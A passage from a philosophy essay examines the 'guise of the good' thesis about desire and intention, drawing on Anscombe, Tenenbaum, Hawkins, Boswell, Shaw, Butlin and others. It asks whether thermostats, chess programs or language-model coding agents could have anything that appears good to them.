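In his *Confessions*, Augustine describes stealing pears because it was forbidden, and says his only motive was wickedness itself. Velleman makes the same point in a purer form with Milton's Satan. Unlike the squash player, who wants to hit his opponent despite thinking it worthless, Satan wants evil *because* it is evil.

In *Intention*, Anscombe held that Satan sees a good in what he does, namely the liberty of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman objects that a Satan who pursued this good would still be a lover of the good, and "a rather sappy Satan". Gregory proposes replacing the guise of the good with a "guise of reasons", the view that we desire to act only in ways we believe we have reason to act. Satan could fit this view, since he could regard the evil of an act as a reason for doing it. But Orsi points out that he would then still care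 about having a justification, even if only by his own contrary standards.

Raz denies that Satan acts for reasons at all. In Raz's view, Satan has deliberately turned his values upside down and is moved by the non-rational allure of being contrary. We can understand this, but only as a degenerate case. David Sussman treats perversity as a marginal case of acting for a reason. He argues that it undermines the agent's own agency, because people who reject justification cut themselves off from the social life that sustains their capacity to act. But it isn't obvious why perverse agents couldn't form a thriving community of their own.

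Anscombe's account of Satan fits Augustine's theft of the pears well, because a boy who steals something forbidden may well enjoy the defiance. Augustine found it hard to believe in crimes with no further motive. *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear* quotes a passage in which he lists the usual motives for murder, such as robbery, fear and revenge, and asks who would believe that a man had killed just for the sake of killing. A Satan with no further motive is harder to describe as seeking some good, but it is also less clear that there could be one.

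An engineer could easily build a system that always chooses the action with the *lowest* expected value. In the notation used earlier for goal-directed control, the action a that it chooses is

argmin Σ P(o | a) × V(o) = argmax Σ P(o | a) × (−V(o)).

The right-hand side describes an ordinary system that seeks the highest expected value but has the opposite values. The systems on the two sides always choose the same actions, so we can't tell from those choices that a system loves what is bad by its own standard. To resemble Satan, it would have to keep V as its standard of what is good and choose things because they are bad by that standard. A chatbot playing a villain may say it is doing this, but it would say so whether or not it had such a standard.

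### Seeing good and not being moved

Michael Stocker called the claim that we desire only the apparent good "clearly and simply false" (quoted in Yao 2019, *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*). His examples include people with depression or accidie, an old name for a listless state in which nothing seems worth the effort. They may still judge certain things good but have no motivation to pursue them.

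The depressed person is consistent with the basic thesis, which claims only that whatever we desire appears good, but is a problem for the converse, that whatever appears good moves us. Tenenbaum has to deal with this problem because he identifies desires with appearances of the good, and so accepts both claims. In *Appearances of the Good* (2007) he argues that someone with accidie thinks certain ways of seeing things as good count only if a condition is met. A bereaved man, for example, might still see the charm of dinner with friends but feel that such pleasures matter only in a life that is going well. If he thinks his isn't, he gives the charm no weight in deciding what to do.

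Another possible reply is that the desire is still there. In *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a writer who has lived through severe depression recalls lying in bed, desperately wanting to get up but feeling as unable to as if she were handcuffed there. Yu's *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire* argues that even people whose depression has left them without feeling can keep dispositions to act or feel in certain ways, which the illness masks. But Andrew Solomon, quoted in Tully's *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* (2017), remembers that the things that used to fill him with joy no longer excited him much. Depression may well block action in some people and weaken desire itself in others.

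A chess program set to analyse a game is a rough parallel, since it may rate a move as winning without playing it. But evaluating something without pursuing it doesn't contradict the basic thesis, in machines or in people. The coding agent raises the opposite difficulty, because it is plainly pursuing something but we don't know whether anything appears good to it.

### Acting against one's own judgment

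Suppose a woman considers everything relevant and concludes that it would be better to go to bed, but watches another episode of a series instead. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. It seems to conflict with Davidson's principle that whoever judges x better than y wants x more than y. By this principle, she should want to go to bed more than she wants to watch, and people who are free to do either of two things normally do the one they want more.

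Davidson's solution distinguishes two judgments. An all-things-considered judgment is relative to the considerations a person has in view, whereas an all-out judgment is unqualified:

All things considered: given all the relevant considerations, going to bed is better than watching the episode.

All-out: watching the episode is better than going to bed.

The woman's all-things-considered judgment doesn't contradict her all-out judgment, just as "the forecast makes rain likely" doesn't contradict "it won't rain". If Davidson's principle concerns all-out judgments, she doesn't violate it, because she judges all-out that the episode is better and also wants it more. She is irrational, since her all-out judgment ought to follow her all-things-considered one, but this fits what most of us think, which is that weakness of will is both possible and irrational.

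The distinction doesn't yet explain how she could make such an obvious mistake. According to a review of Tenenbaum's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he explains this with an idea from Descartes. Someone who follows a geometrical proof grasps directly why the theorem is true, while someone who only remembers that there was a proof can more easily come to doubt it. Likewise, late in the evening the woman may know that there are good reasons to sleep but no longer grasp them directly.

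A language-model agent might compare two repairs in writing, conclude that rewriting the parser is better, and then add a quick patch instead. The written comparison looks like an all-things-considered judgment. We could say that whatever led the system to choose the patch was the agent's all-out judgment. But if we call it that only because it produced the choice, the agent will judge its choices best by definition, as in Hobbes's version of the thesis. We have more evidence in the woman's case, because she can tell us what seemed good about the episode.

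### Animals and small children

A dog or a toddler can want to play ball, but probably neither believes that playing ball is good. Velleman argues that such a belief requires the concept "good", which small children lack. Children must have desires before they have this concept, since adults presumably teach it by training those desires.

Comparing desire to an illusion doesn't by itself answer this objection. On the usual view of perception, a stick can look bent only to someone with the concept "bent", so a ball game could look good only to someone with the concept "good". A defender might restrict the thesis to adults' desires, but Hawkins thinks this gives up too much. The experience of wanting stays much the same as we grow up, even though what we want changes, and that experience made it natural to describe desire as evaluative.

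Hawkins defends the thesis only for desires that simply come over us, as opposed to those we form because we recognize reasons for them. She leaves open whether whims or thirst involve any evaluation, and since people can act on these too, she takes no position on intentional action. One of her examples is Frances, a young badger in a children's book who likes her lunch to "come out even". If the sandwich takes twelve bites, the pickle must too, and the milk must take twelve sips. Frances has no beliefs about the worth of this ritual, but it strikes her as a good thing to do.

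Hawkins calls such states evaluative impressions, feelings in which a response seems to fit an object. She thinks a child can have them before it has the concept "good", though this description doesn't fully explain how something could appear good to someone without that concept. She then uses Velleman's point about teaching to support her view. A parent says "Isn't that juice good?" to a child for whom drinking juice already makes sense, so the child can connect the word with a feeling it has. Later the parent calls broccoli good, and the child, who dislikes broccoli, begins to learn that there can be reasons it doesn't feel. Adults also have evaluative impressions, which can conflict with their judgment, as they do in the mother at the bath. Hawkins admits that her evidence comes mainly from what desire feels like and that the theory needs much more empirical work.

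Animals offer a closer parallel to machines than the other cases do. The squash player and the woman watching television act or feel against their own judgment, so a machine could resemble them only if it made such judgments. Satan needs a standard of goodness to defy. The depressed person sees good but doesn't pursue it. A dog chasing a ball needs no such judgment or standard. It adjusts what it does until it gets the ball, and it could not say, or even explicitly think, that getting the ball is good. The same description fits a chess program playing to win or, on a simpler level, a robotic vacuum cleaner.

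The coding agent fits the description less neatly because it uses the word "good" fluently. But its fluency doesn't show that any judgment about goodness guides its edits. If none does, the agent pursues its goal much as the dog pursues the ball.

The dog and the coding agent are most alike in their behaviour. Hawkins, however, bases evaluative impressions on affect, a continuous, felt responsiveness to the world. She denies that newborn babies have desires in her sense, although they have drives and reflexes, so behaviour that serves an end is not enough for her, even in a human being. The review of Tenenbaum's book likewise contrasts the real desires we attribute to animals with the merely metaphorical ones we sometimes attribute to machines. We have grounds for attributing affect to a dog, because it shows excitement when someone picks up the ball and its body and brain are a good deal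 like ours. We have no comparable grounds in the case of the coding agent, so Hawkins's defence covers the dog but not the agent.

### Attraction without apparent good

Like defenders of the thesis, Yao holds that we can't make sense of just any want. In an example she borrows from Anscombe, a man carefully collects all the green books in his house and spreads them out on the roof. We are no less baffled if he says he finds this intrinsically good. If he tells us it keeps woodpeckers away, we can understand him, and then criticize or admire him as we do other people. So he has to want it for a reason that we can understand a human being having, and calling it "good" isn't enough.

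Yao thinks that what naturally attracts human beings sets this limit, whether or not it appears good. "Because it's so shiny!" and "Because it's so huge!" both make a want immediately intelligible, and we needn't suppose that the speaker sees shininess or hugeness as good. We can also refine such an attraction, as when we learn to tell real charm in conversation from flattery, without ever concluding that charm is good. Yao distinguishes the undesirable, which is bad but may still attract us, from what she calls the "adesirable", such as drinking cans of paint, which doesn't attract human beings at all.

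A defender can reply that being attracted to a shiny thing is the same as having it seem good in some small way. Yao says that this needs an argument, and she is right that her examples don't provide one. But they don't refute the reply either, because they leave open what attraction involves.

Yao also discusses a case that resembles the training of a machine. Thomas Nagel imagined a person who wants a drink from a vending machine and tries to put a coin into a nearby pencil sharpener. Setiya suggests that we can understand this as an action once we learn that conditioning produced the disposition to do it. Yao answers that learning this may only strengthen our impression of a mechanism at work. Similarly, training explains where a coding agent's pursuit of passing tests came from, but not what, if anything, attracts the agent. Yao's limit doesn't settle this either, because it concerns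 what attracts human beings.

### Wanting without valuing

Döring and Eker go further than Yao and argue that wanting requires no evaluation. In one of their examples, you are at a business meeting and remember a joke that would offend your colleagues and isn't even funny. You see nothing good in telling it, but you might still want to. In another, Pauline wants to see a new French film that critics either love or hate. She will regard watching it as good if the film is good and as a waste of time if it isn't, and she has no idea yet which it is.

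Pauline is not a very convincing counterexample, because the thesis only requires her to see good in some respect, and the chance of a masterpiece may appeal to her. Döring and Eker's point about lasting desires is stronger. You can want to live a long and healthy life while you are in a dreamless sleep, when nothing appears good to you. A defender could reply that the sleeper is still disposed to find such a life good when thinking about it. Döring and Eker answer that the disposition might never show itself, in which case the desire exists without the evaluation. The sleeper example refutes any version of the thesis on which a desire requires a present experience of goodness, but not a version that requires only the disposition.

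On their own view, a lasting desire is a set of dispositions. Someone who wants p must be disposed to do things that he or she believes will help bring p about, and must not be certain that nothing he or she could do would help. They suggest that a desire also disposes us to form long-term intentions and fit them into our plans, whereas we have to plan around a compulsive urge. So they can say that Quinn's man either has only a compulsion to turn on radios or really wants to turn them on and has a very odd goal. They add that he would only be more puzzling if he believed that turning on radios is good in itself.

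The coding agent comes much closer to wanting something on this view than on Hawkins's. It tries whatever edits look likely to make the tests pass and fits them into a plan. Döring and Eker don't claim that their list of dispositions is complete, and the agent may not really *take* an edit to help but only behave as if it did. But settling that question wouldn't require finding anything that appears good to the agent.

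### What the examples can settle

Some examples show that a particular version of the thesis is too strong. Watson's cases show that we sometimes desire things we don't, on reflection, believe to be good. Small children have desires before they have the concept "good", so desiring can't require that concept. In both cases, defenders of the thesis have been able to adopt a weaker version.

Tenenbaum calls the exchange of examples a stalemate. Defenders describe wants that seem to make no sense until we hear what is good about the thing wanted, and critics describe people whose wants don't seem to match their evaluations. He suspects that examples won't be conclusive without principled arguments, and notes that Setiya, who rejects the thesis, makes a similar point.

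## How something could appear good to a system without the concept of goodness

Dogs and small children want things without having the concept "good". Many defenders of the guise of the good reply that the things dogs and children want still appear good to them, but this helps only if we know what it is for something to appear good. Philosophers have given several accounts, and something could appear good to a machine on one account but not on another.

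The accounts differ mostly over whether goodness belongs to the content of a mental state or to the attitude. Believing, hoping and fearing that it is raining are different attitudes with the same content. If goodness is part of the content, someone who wants tea represents it as good, much as she might represent it as hot. If goodness belongs to the attitude, wanting is itself a favourable way of representing things, and the content is only that she has some tea.

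### Goodness as part of what a desire represents

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie independently proposed that desire is a perception of goodness. This perception is more like seeing that someone looks like Mikhail Gorbachev than like a simple perception such as feeling cold. Seeing the resemblance takes a good deal of processing but isn't a belief, since a man can look like Gorbachev to us when we know he is someone else.

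Stampe supports the comparison by arguing that someone can consistently say "I believe this is good, although it doesn't seem good to me", but not "I want this, although it doesn't seem good to me". This contrast shows that wanting something differs from believing it is good. It gives less support to the claim that wanting is a perception of goodness, because Stampe treats "it doesn't seem good to me" as another way of saying "I don't want it", and critics of the thesis would reject that equivalence.

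Perceiving something as good may not require the concept "good". Many philosophers think that we can see a precise shade of green without having a concept of that shade, and Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, is optimistic that desires can represent value in the same way. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, disagrees, and thinks that something can look like a reason to you only if you use the concept of a reason. A young child's desire for ice cream then wouldn't make choosing it rational, although an adult's would, and Shaw sees no good grounds for treating the two desires so differently.

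On this account, a machine would need an internal state that represents an option as good, and would have to rely on that state. In Boswell's example, seeing John Rawls in the doorway gives you some reason to believe he is there, but imagining him there does not. A coding agent may write "this is the better fix" in its notes, but that sentence might guide its edits no more than a line it writes for a character in a story. The state must also represent goodness itself, not something that merely goes along with it. A chess program's evaluation of a position tracks its chances of winning, so the simplest view is that the evaluation represents those chances, and nothing in the program has to represent winning as good.

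### Goodness in the attitude

To believe something is to regard it as true. Truth must belong to the attitude of believing, not to the content of the belief. If the content of the belief "fish swim" were really "it is true that fish swim", then believing that would mean regarding it as true too, and we would have to add "it is true that" again, without end. Some philosophers think that goodness is related to desire in the same way.

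Karl Schafer's version, as Shaw reports it, starts from perception. When you see that it is raining, your experience presents rain as something that is the case, but you don't see that it is *true* that it is raining. Similarly, a desire to go for a walk presents walking as something you ought to do, though its content is only that you go for a walk. Schafer calls this the desire's "imperatival" force. An intention has the same force and content, so when you form the intention to walk, you endorse what the desire already presented to you.

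Tenenbaum holds that the good is the formal end of desire, as truth is the formal end of belief. Every belief aims at truth, whatever the belief is about. Tenenbaum thinks the mistake in saying "I believe that p, but it is not true that p" shows that believing p involves holding p to be true. Desiring something likewise involves holding it to be good, though only provisionally. The desire becomes an intention when the agent holds the thing to be good without qualification.

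On Schafer's account, a machine would need states that present actions as things to be done, and a further step at which it could endorse or refuse them. A coding agent thinks of several edits and rejects some, but a simple rule that picks the highest-scoring edit also rejects the rest. Tenenbaum's account requires more, because if desire aims at the good as belief aims at the truth, a desire can be mistaken even when the agent gets what it wants. A thermostat set to 20 degrees can misread the temperature, but nothing in it could count as discovering that 20 degrees was the wrong target. Likewise, nothing in a chess program could count as discovering that winning was the wrong goal. A coding agent that stops work on a feature nobody needs comes closer, but it may only have learned to check what users want.

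Shaw objects that neither philosopher explains what this special attitude is. Goodness is in the content if I hold it true that walking is good, and in the attitude if I hold walking good, but this doesn't tell us how the two states differ apart from the way we describe them. Until someone explains the difference, we can't tell whether a machine has one, the other or neither.

### Dave and the car

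Boswell's objection to the attitude view starts from a true story. A man called Dave was walking down a quiet street late one night when he saw a car coming. By his own account, he had never considered suicide and wasn't sad. It occurred to him that he should kneel in the road and be hit by the car. "It seemed to make perfect sense to me," he said later, and he knelt. The car screeched to a halt, and the driver demanded to know what he was doing. Dave couldn't tell him, and about 25 years later he still couldn't explain it.

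Defenders of the guise of the good often say that when we act for reasons, our actions make sense to us because we see some good in them. Yet kneeling struck Dave as exactly what he should do, even though he could find no reason for it. Boswell concludes that an action makes sense to an agent only if the agent sees some *particular* kind of good in it. It isn't enough for the action to appear good, or to appear to be what the agent should do.

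This gives Boswell an answer to a case of Setiya's, in which someone drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. Being told that she thinks her love of Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee doesn't help us make sense of what she does. But if she thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, we can understand her aim, even if we wonder where she got the idea. In another of Boswell's cases, a woman feels that there is a reason to turn a knob, which makes her turning it no less strange. If she instead desperately feels that turning it will free her from a dungeon, turning it makes sense to her, even though she knows that the door is locked.

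The attitude view cannot easily account for these particular goods, because on that view every desire involves the same favourable attitude. Boswell considers two ways of adding them to the view and rejects both.

One view is that different desires involve different attitudes, so that an appetite for a treat presents the treat *as tasty*. But tastiness is a property of treats, so a state that presents a treat as tasty seems to have the content that the treat is tasty. Boswell's general principle is that if an attitude presents X as P, and the thing the attitude is about could have P, then P belongs to the content, unless only representations can have P. Only representations, such as beliefs and sentences, can be true, so the principle leaves truth in the attitude of believing. But it moves tastiness, beauty and health into the content, which turns the attitude view into the view it was meant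 to replace.

Tenenbaum's answer is that people desire things from particular perspectives. For example, Sue throws stones at Ms. S's boat because she enviously desires to damage it. She doesn't need to have any thought about envy, because her envy shows in how the boat and the stones look to her. Boswell replies that Sue may have no idea that she is envious and may think only that Ms. S needs taking down a peg. Her envy then explains the stone-throwing to us, but it isn't the point that *she* sees in it. Boswell thinks that adding that she is conscious of her perspective only adds more content.

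His general argument runs like this:

1. If an agent does something for a reason, doing it makes sense to her.
2. It makes sense to her because she has mental access to some particular kind of good, real or apparent, in doing it.
3. This access must be conscious.
4. Whatever she is conscious of is part of the content of her conscious state.
5. So some kind of good is part of the content of the state that makes her action make sense to her.

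The third step matters most for machines, because it seems to imply that a system without consciousness never acts for a reason in the full sense. Boswell supports it by changing Dave's story. In the new version, months of therapy reveal that Dave had a repressed fear of seeming a failure to his father, and that kneeling was a kind of prayer for forgiveness. This explains why he knelt, but kneeling still made no sense to him at the time. The case shows that a good hidden from the agent isn't enough. But Dave couldn't report the fear or use it in his thinking, and he didn't experience it either. A machine might be able to report a consideration and reason from it without experiencing anything, and the case doesn't show whether that would be enough.

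Dave's story is also less decisive than Boswell suggests. It is one man's memory of a strange moment, and he said that kneeling seemed to make perfect sense. Someone who favours the attitude view might say that it did make sense to him until the driver asked his question.

### States with the function of tracking reasons

Boswell distinguishes being guided by the good from being guided by it through having access to it. He cites Amir Saemi's *Aiming at the Good* for the view that the guise of the good is the claim that agents who act for reasons have the good as a formal aim. Boswell objects that one can have an aim and be guided toward it blindly, "as a dynamical system is guided by an attractor". A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is a simple example. He also sketches a theory on which an agent's good is whatever a perfect version of that agent would desire. On this theory, an agent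 could be heading for the good simply because of how its dispositions work, without any idea that anything was good.

Shaw develops the idea of function further to explain the attitude that Schafer and Tenenbaum left unexplained. In Shaw's sense, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Animals still have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so the function of hearts is to pump blood. On Shaw's view, perception presents things as true because its function is to represent them accurately, and desires present things as worth doing because they belong to a system whose function is to move us toward what we have reason to do.

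Shaw's account covers only basic desires, such as wanting something sweet or feeling an urge to hug someone, which arise without any decision. The mechanisms that produce them survived because they moved our ancestors to eat, drink, flee and mate. Shaw assumes that we have prudential reasons to do such things, and concludes that these mechanisms make us skilled at responding to reasons, as practice makes an archer skilled at hitting targets.

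Suppose you pass a punnet of strawberries in a market. Your attention keeps returning to how plump and red they are, and you feel an impulse to count this in favour of eating them. You can treat their redness as a reason, by giving it weight when you decide what to do, without thinking that it is a reason, and a child could do the same.

A desire of this kind can also persist after a person changes their mind about what they have reason to do. Shaw imagines Tom, who wants a slice of dry cake because of its thick chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and no pleasure. Tom believes this and now thinks that the coating counts against eating the cake, but he still feels drawn to it. If his desire were a belief that he had a reason to eat the cake, as Gregory holds, it should have disappeared when he changed his mind. On Shaw's account, the desire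 comes from a skill that is generally reliable but misfires in this situation.

This answers the complaint that the attitude is mysterious, but it may not satisfy Boswell. He borrows Philip Clark's example of a person who spray-paints one shoe to make it slightly heavier than the other and can't say why that matters. The painter treats a feature of the action as counting in its favour, just as you do with the strawberries, but we are still baffled. Shaw could reply that no mechanism with the right history would normally produce such a desire. That explains why the strawberries are different, but it appeals to your ancestry rather than to anything you see.

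Shaw discusses only living things, but the underlying notion of function doesn't require life. Training preserves changes to a network that help it earn reward, so those changes persist because of their effects. A chess program's evaluations can therefore have the function of tracking its chances of winning. It is much harder to say that they track *reasons*. Animals plausibly have reasons to eat and drink, because they will die if they don't, but it isn't clear that a chess program has any reason to win. The reasons that the coding agent learned to track might all be the programmer's.

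### Whether desire presents goodness or reasons

So far "good" has stood for several ideas, including what one should do and what one has reason to do. In *Desiring Under the Proper Guise*, Milona and Schroeder argue that if desire presents any of these, it presents reasons. They accept for the sake of argument that desire involves something like a perception, and ask what it could be a perception of.

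Their rule for assigning content is that a claim about what a kind of perception represents is plausible only if such perceptions are normally accurate in a well-functioning subject, or if we can explain the errors as we explain illusions. If someone proposed that our experiences as of squares are about triangles, we would object that nearly all of these experiences would then be wrong, since we normally have them when looking at squares. Perceptions can be systematically wrong, but we can usually explain why. For example, a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because a sound usually comes from whatever is moving in time with it.

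If desire presents things as good for the person who has it, then a great many ordinary desires for other people are mistaken. For example, Kunal hears that a friend of a friend is up for promotion and wants her to get it, though this would normally do him no good. If desire instead presents things as good from no one's point of view in particular, then many desires for ourselves are mistaken. When every runner in a race wants to win, each runner's desire presents his own victory as better than anyone else's, and at most one of them can be right.

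Milona and Schroeder propose that when you want something, and an action would help you get it, you perceive that fact as a reason to take the action. Unlike goodness, which belongs to outcomes the runners share, a reason is for a particular person to do something. Each runner can therefore have a reason to sprint at the end, and all their perceptions can be accurate.

Two chess programs playing each other are in the same position as the runners. If each program's evaluations presented its own victory as good from no particular point of view, one of the programs would always be mistaken. It is more natural to think that each program's evaluations present certain moves as the ones *it* should make. But Milona and Schroeder's rule also counts against reading too much into a machine's states. Suppose that some state of the coding agent grows stronger as the tests get closer to passing, however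 pointless the tests are. Interpreting the state as representing goodness makes it wrong whenever the tests are pointless, while interpreting it as representing progress with the tests makes it nearly always right. And for the state to represent reasons accurately, the agent would have to have reasons to make tests pass, which Quinn's example of the man with the radios gives us grounds to doubt.

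### The dispute over language agents

Some philosophers think language agents already have desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their case in *AI Wellbeing* mainly on agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a written backstory and a running record of what it observes. A language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent's backstory gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in the town, asked them what they would like to do there and used their answers in its plans.

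Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the leading theories of belief and desire and find that this agent satisfies most of them:

- On a dispositional theory, to want a party is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if one's beliefs were true.
- On an interpretationist theory, the agent wants a party if we can best make sense of its behaviour by saying so. It would be hard to find anything else that unites all those conversations.
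- On a representational theory, the agent needs an inner representation of the party that causes it to act in the right ways. The agent has a sentence in its memory that does this.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that desire doesn't require consciousness. If intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that some theories of desire imply otherwise. If wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, and pleasure has to be conscious, then an unconscious agent wants nothing. Theories that define desire by how the human mind works might also imply that language agents have no desires.

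None of the theories that support attributing desires to the party-planner require anything to seem good to it. If one of them is right, a machine could want a party without the party seeming good to it, though a defender of the guise of the good will say that these theories leave out part of what desire is.

Butlin replied to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *The Agency in Language Agents*. The abstract on PhilPeople raises the possibility that language agents are not agents at all, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. Butlin accepts that many are agents, but he thinks that a desire has a much richer role than a representation of a goal, and that existing language agents probably have no desires.

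The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the many effects of an ordinary desire. Nora, who wants tea, will typically make some. She will also feel an urge for it if she has to wait, enjoy the thought of it, find her mind going back to it and think that tea seems a good idea. The sentence about the party leads to plans and has some effect on what the agent attends to, since Park's agents consider their goals when deciding whether a new observation matters. But it has these effects because a language model reads it and writes what would fit, and the model could do the same with a sentence about a character in a novel. Calling the sentence a desire just because it leads to plans seems premature.

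### What makes a state an evaluation

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asked what a state must do to represent something as good or bad. He was interested in experiences that feel good or bad, but set consciousness aside and looked for the other conditions for having them.

One possible condition for a state to evaluate something is that it tracks how good or bad the thing is. Butlin gives more attention to the state's effects. If it evaluates an action, such as pressing a bruise, it should make the system continue or stop. If it evaluates a situation, such as a beautiful view, it should make the system pursue or avoid it, and if it evaluates an object, such as a rearing cobra, it should make the system approach or back away. These effects can be immediate or come through learning. By contrast, a conditioned habit of turning left at a certain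 junction doesn't evaluate the junction. Butlin also suggests, more tentatively, that an evaluation should feed into further thinking rather than cause action directly.

These conditions give different results for different parts of AI systems. In the simplest kind of training, a reward arrives only after the network has processed its input, so it doesn't affect that processing, and Butlin doesn't think it gives the system an experience that evaluates the input. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, has a better candidate for such an experience. One of its networks assesses possible future positions and makes the program more likely to choose moves that lead to good ones, even when the program is no longer learning. Some game-playing systems instead produce a value for each available action. Butlin compares these values to feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of evaluation and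 don't feed into more thinking.

He also answers the objection that only living things have interests that can go well or badly. He replies that animals have good and bad experiences connected with reproduction, which isn't about keeping themselves alive. He thinks experience depends on inner processes, and a machine could copy the ones behind these experiences. This helps with the question of what a machine could feel, but it doesn't give a chess program a *reason* to win, so the difficulty for Shaw's account remains.

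### Desire, feeling and consciousness

Butlin's conditions leave open whether an evaluation could exist without consciousness. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, argues that it probably could, though not in just any system that pursues a goal. He distinguishes behavioural desire, which is being motivated to do something, from attitudinal desire, which he thinks involves a positive emotion or similar state toward the thing, or a disposition to have one. George H. W. Bush said of a budget deal with the Democrats that he "didn't want to, but felt I had to". He was motivated to make the deal but had no enthusiasm for it, so he wanted it only in the behavioural sense.

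This is close to Hawkins's view that things appear good to children and animals through affect. Mogensen cites experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman that suggest affect doesn't require consciousness. The researchers flashed happy, neutral or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they did change how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty people poured and drank. Critics suspect that the faces caused slight changes in feeling that people didn't notice. If the usual interpretation is right, something can affect us for better or worse without our feeling it, and an appearance of value might not need consciousness either.

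Mogensen sees a different obstacle for language models. Many theories of emotion give a central place to monitoring the body, such as registering a racing heart, and language models typically have no body to monitor. He adds that these theories may describe only how emotions arise in animals and miss how they could arise in something else.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini face a similar demand from philosophers who think only "genuine attraction" counts toward a good life. They suggest that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it has reasoned its way there from its basic goals, rather than acting from habit or because something has hijacked it. I find this unconvincing because it covers only the means to an agent's goals. Quinn's man could reason carefully about how to reach a radio on a high shelf without being any more attracted to having it on.

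Two recent talks take opposite sides on whether machines could have the right kind of desire. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* criticizes existing ways of distinguishing genuine desires from compulsions and proposes two new theories, both of which imply that AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all. *Desire homuncularism* develops a late idea of Daniel Dennett's, that a system really cares about something only if its parts have simpler cares of their own. A volunteer club's aims come from what its members want, so they shift when new members join, whereas a corporation that replaces an employee still pursues profit. On this view AlphaGo doesn't care about winning, and language models may be much the same, though nothing in principle prevents a machine from having parts that care. The proposal captures a common intuition about living things, but it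 needs a further argument to show that caring couldn't arise in a system whose parts are indifferent.

The table applies the main accounts to a thermostat, a chess program that evaluates positions much as AlphaGo does, and a language-model agent like the one that repairs failing tests. Most defenders of these accounts don't discuss machines, so many entries show only what the accounts seem to imply.

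| What an appearance of value is | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief or perception that something is good | No. It represents at most the temperature. | Probably not. Its evaluations track its chances of winning. | Unclear. It uses the word "good", but a judgment about goodness may not guide what it does. |
| An attitude that presents an action as something to be done | No. There is no step at which it could refuse. | Weak case. It compares moves, but perhaps only by calculation. | Better case. It considers edits and rejects some, though this may not amount to endorsing the rest. |
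| Holding something good, with the good as the formal end of desire | No. It can't find out that its setting is a bad one. | No. It can misjudge a move but can't question winning. | Unclear. It may stop when a task is pointless, perhaps only because of its training. |
| A state with the function of tracking the agent's own reasons | No. It has no evident reasons of its own. | Doubtful. Training can supply a function, but perhaps not a reason to win. | Doubtful. The reasons may all be the user's. |
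| Conscious access to a particular kind of good | No evidence. | No evidence. | Unknown. It can name particular goods, but this doesn't show that it is conscious of them. |
| An evaluation that motivates and feeds into further thinking | No. The reading switches the heating directly. | Yes, if tracking its chances of winning is enough. | Possible, if internal evaluations help to choose its actions. |
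| Positive affect, conscious or not | No. | No evidence. | Doubtful if affect requires monitoring a body. |

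## Accounts of intention that do without an appearance of value

We don't know whether anything appears good to a coding agent, but we might still be able to find out whether it acts intentionally if we can explain what intention is without mentioning goodness. Philosophers have proposed several such accounts, and computer scientists have turned some into software and mathematics. These accounts help only if an artificial agent could satisfy them and they don't rely on a judgment of value under another name.

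### A pro-attitude and a belief

In 1963 Davidson proposed that we act with an intention when a "primary reason" explains what we do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Intention*, a primary reason consists of a pro-attitude towards actions with some feature and a belief that this action has that feature. Pro-attitudes include wanting, valuing and feeling obliged. For Davidson the reason must also cause the action. A woman may want both to get fresh air and to annoy her neighbour, and believe that opening the window will do both. If only the first want caused her to open it, she opened it to get fresh air.

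The coding agent seems to have something like both parts. Something in it favours edits that bring the tests closer to passing, and it has information about which edits those are. If a pro-attitude is only this kind of favouring, the agent acts for reasons, but so does Quinn's man who turns on every radio he finds. If a pro-attitude must also involve seeing some point in the action, it is hard to distinguish from an appearance of good.

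Davidson later came close to the second view. By 1978 he had noticed that someone can intend to write a book review before taking any step towards it, so an intention can't just be a way of describing an action in progress. He then identified intentions with all-out judgments that an action is desirable, the same judgments he used to explain weakness of will. His later account therefore belongs with the guise of the good.

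The causal part of the account has its own problem, which philosophers call deviant causal chains. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that they would justify, but he didn't let go intentionally. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a computer science paper by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), retells another well-known case. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

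The attitudes evidently have to cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of saying what that way is. One common suggestion is that they must guide the movement while it happens and correct it if it goes off course. Nothing guided the climber's fingers. The coding agent does well by this standard. But suppose the error messages from the failing tests fill up the disk, the computer crashes, and it restores an old version of the code that happens to pass. The agent's work has led to the tests passing, but the agent didn't make them pass. We can distinguish this accident from an ordinary run by its lack of guidance, without mentioning value. However, a thermostat also corrects the temperature when it drifts, so we can't use guidance to tell which guided systems have pro-attitudes.

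### Plans that limit later deliberation

Michael Bratman's 1987 planning theory starts from the fact that people decide things in advance. He argued that an intention is neither a strong desire nor a judgment about what is best. Suppose a man can stop at only one of two bookshops on his way home, finds them equally attractive, and judges neither better. He can still settle on one, and once he has, he intends to go there and plans his route accordingly.

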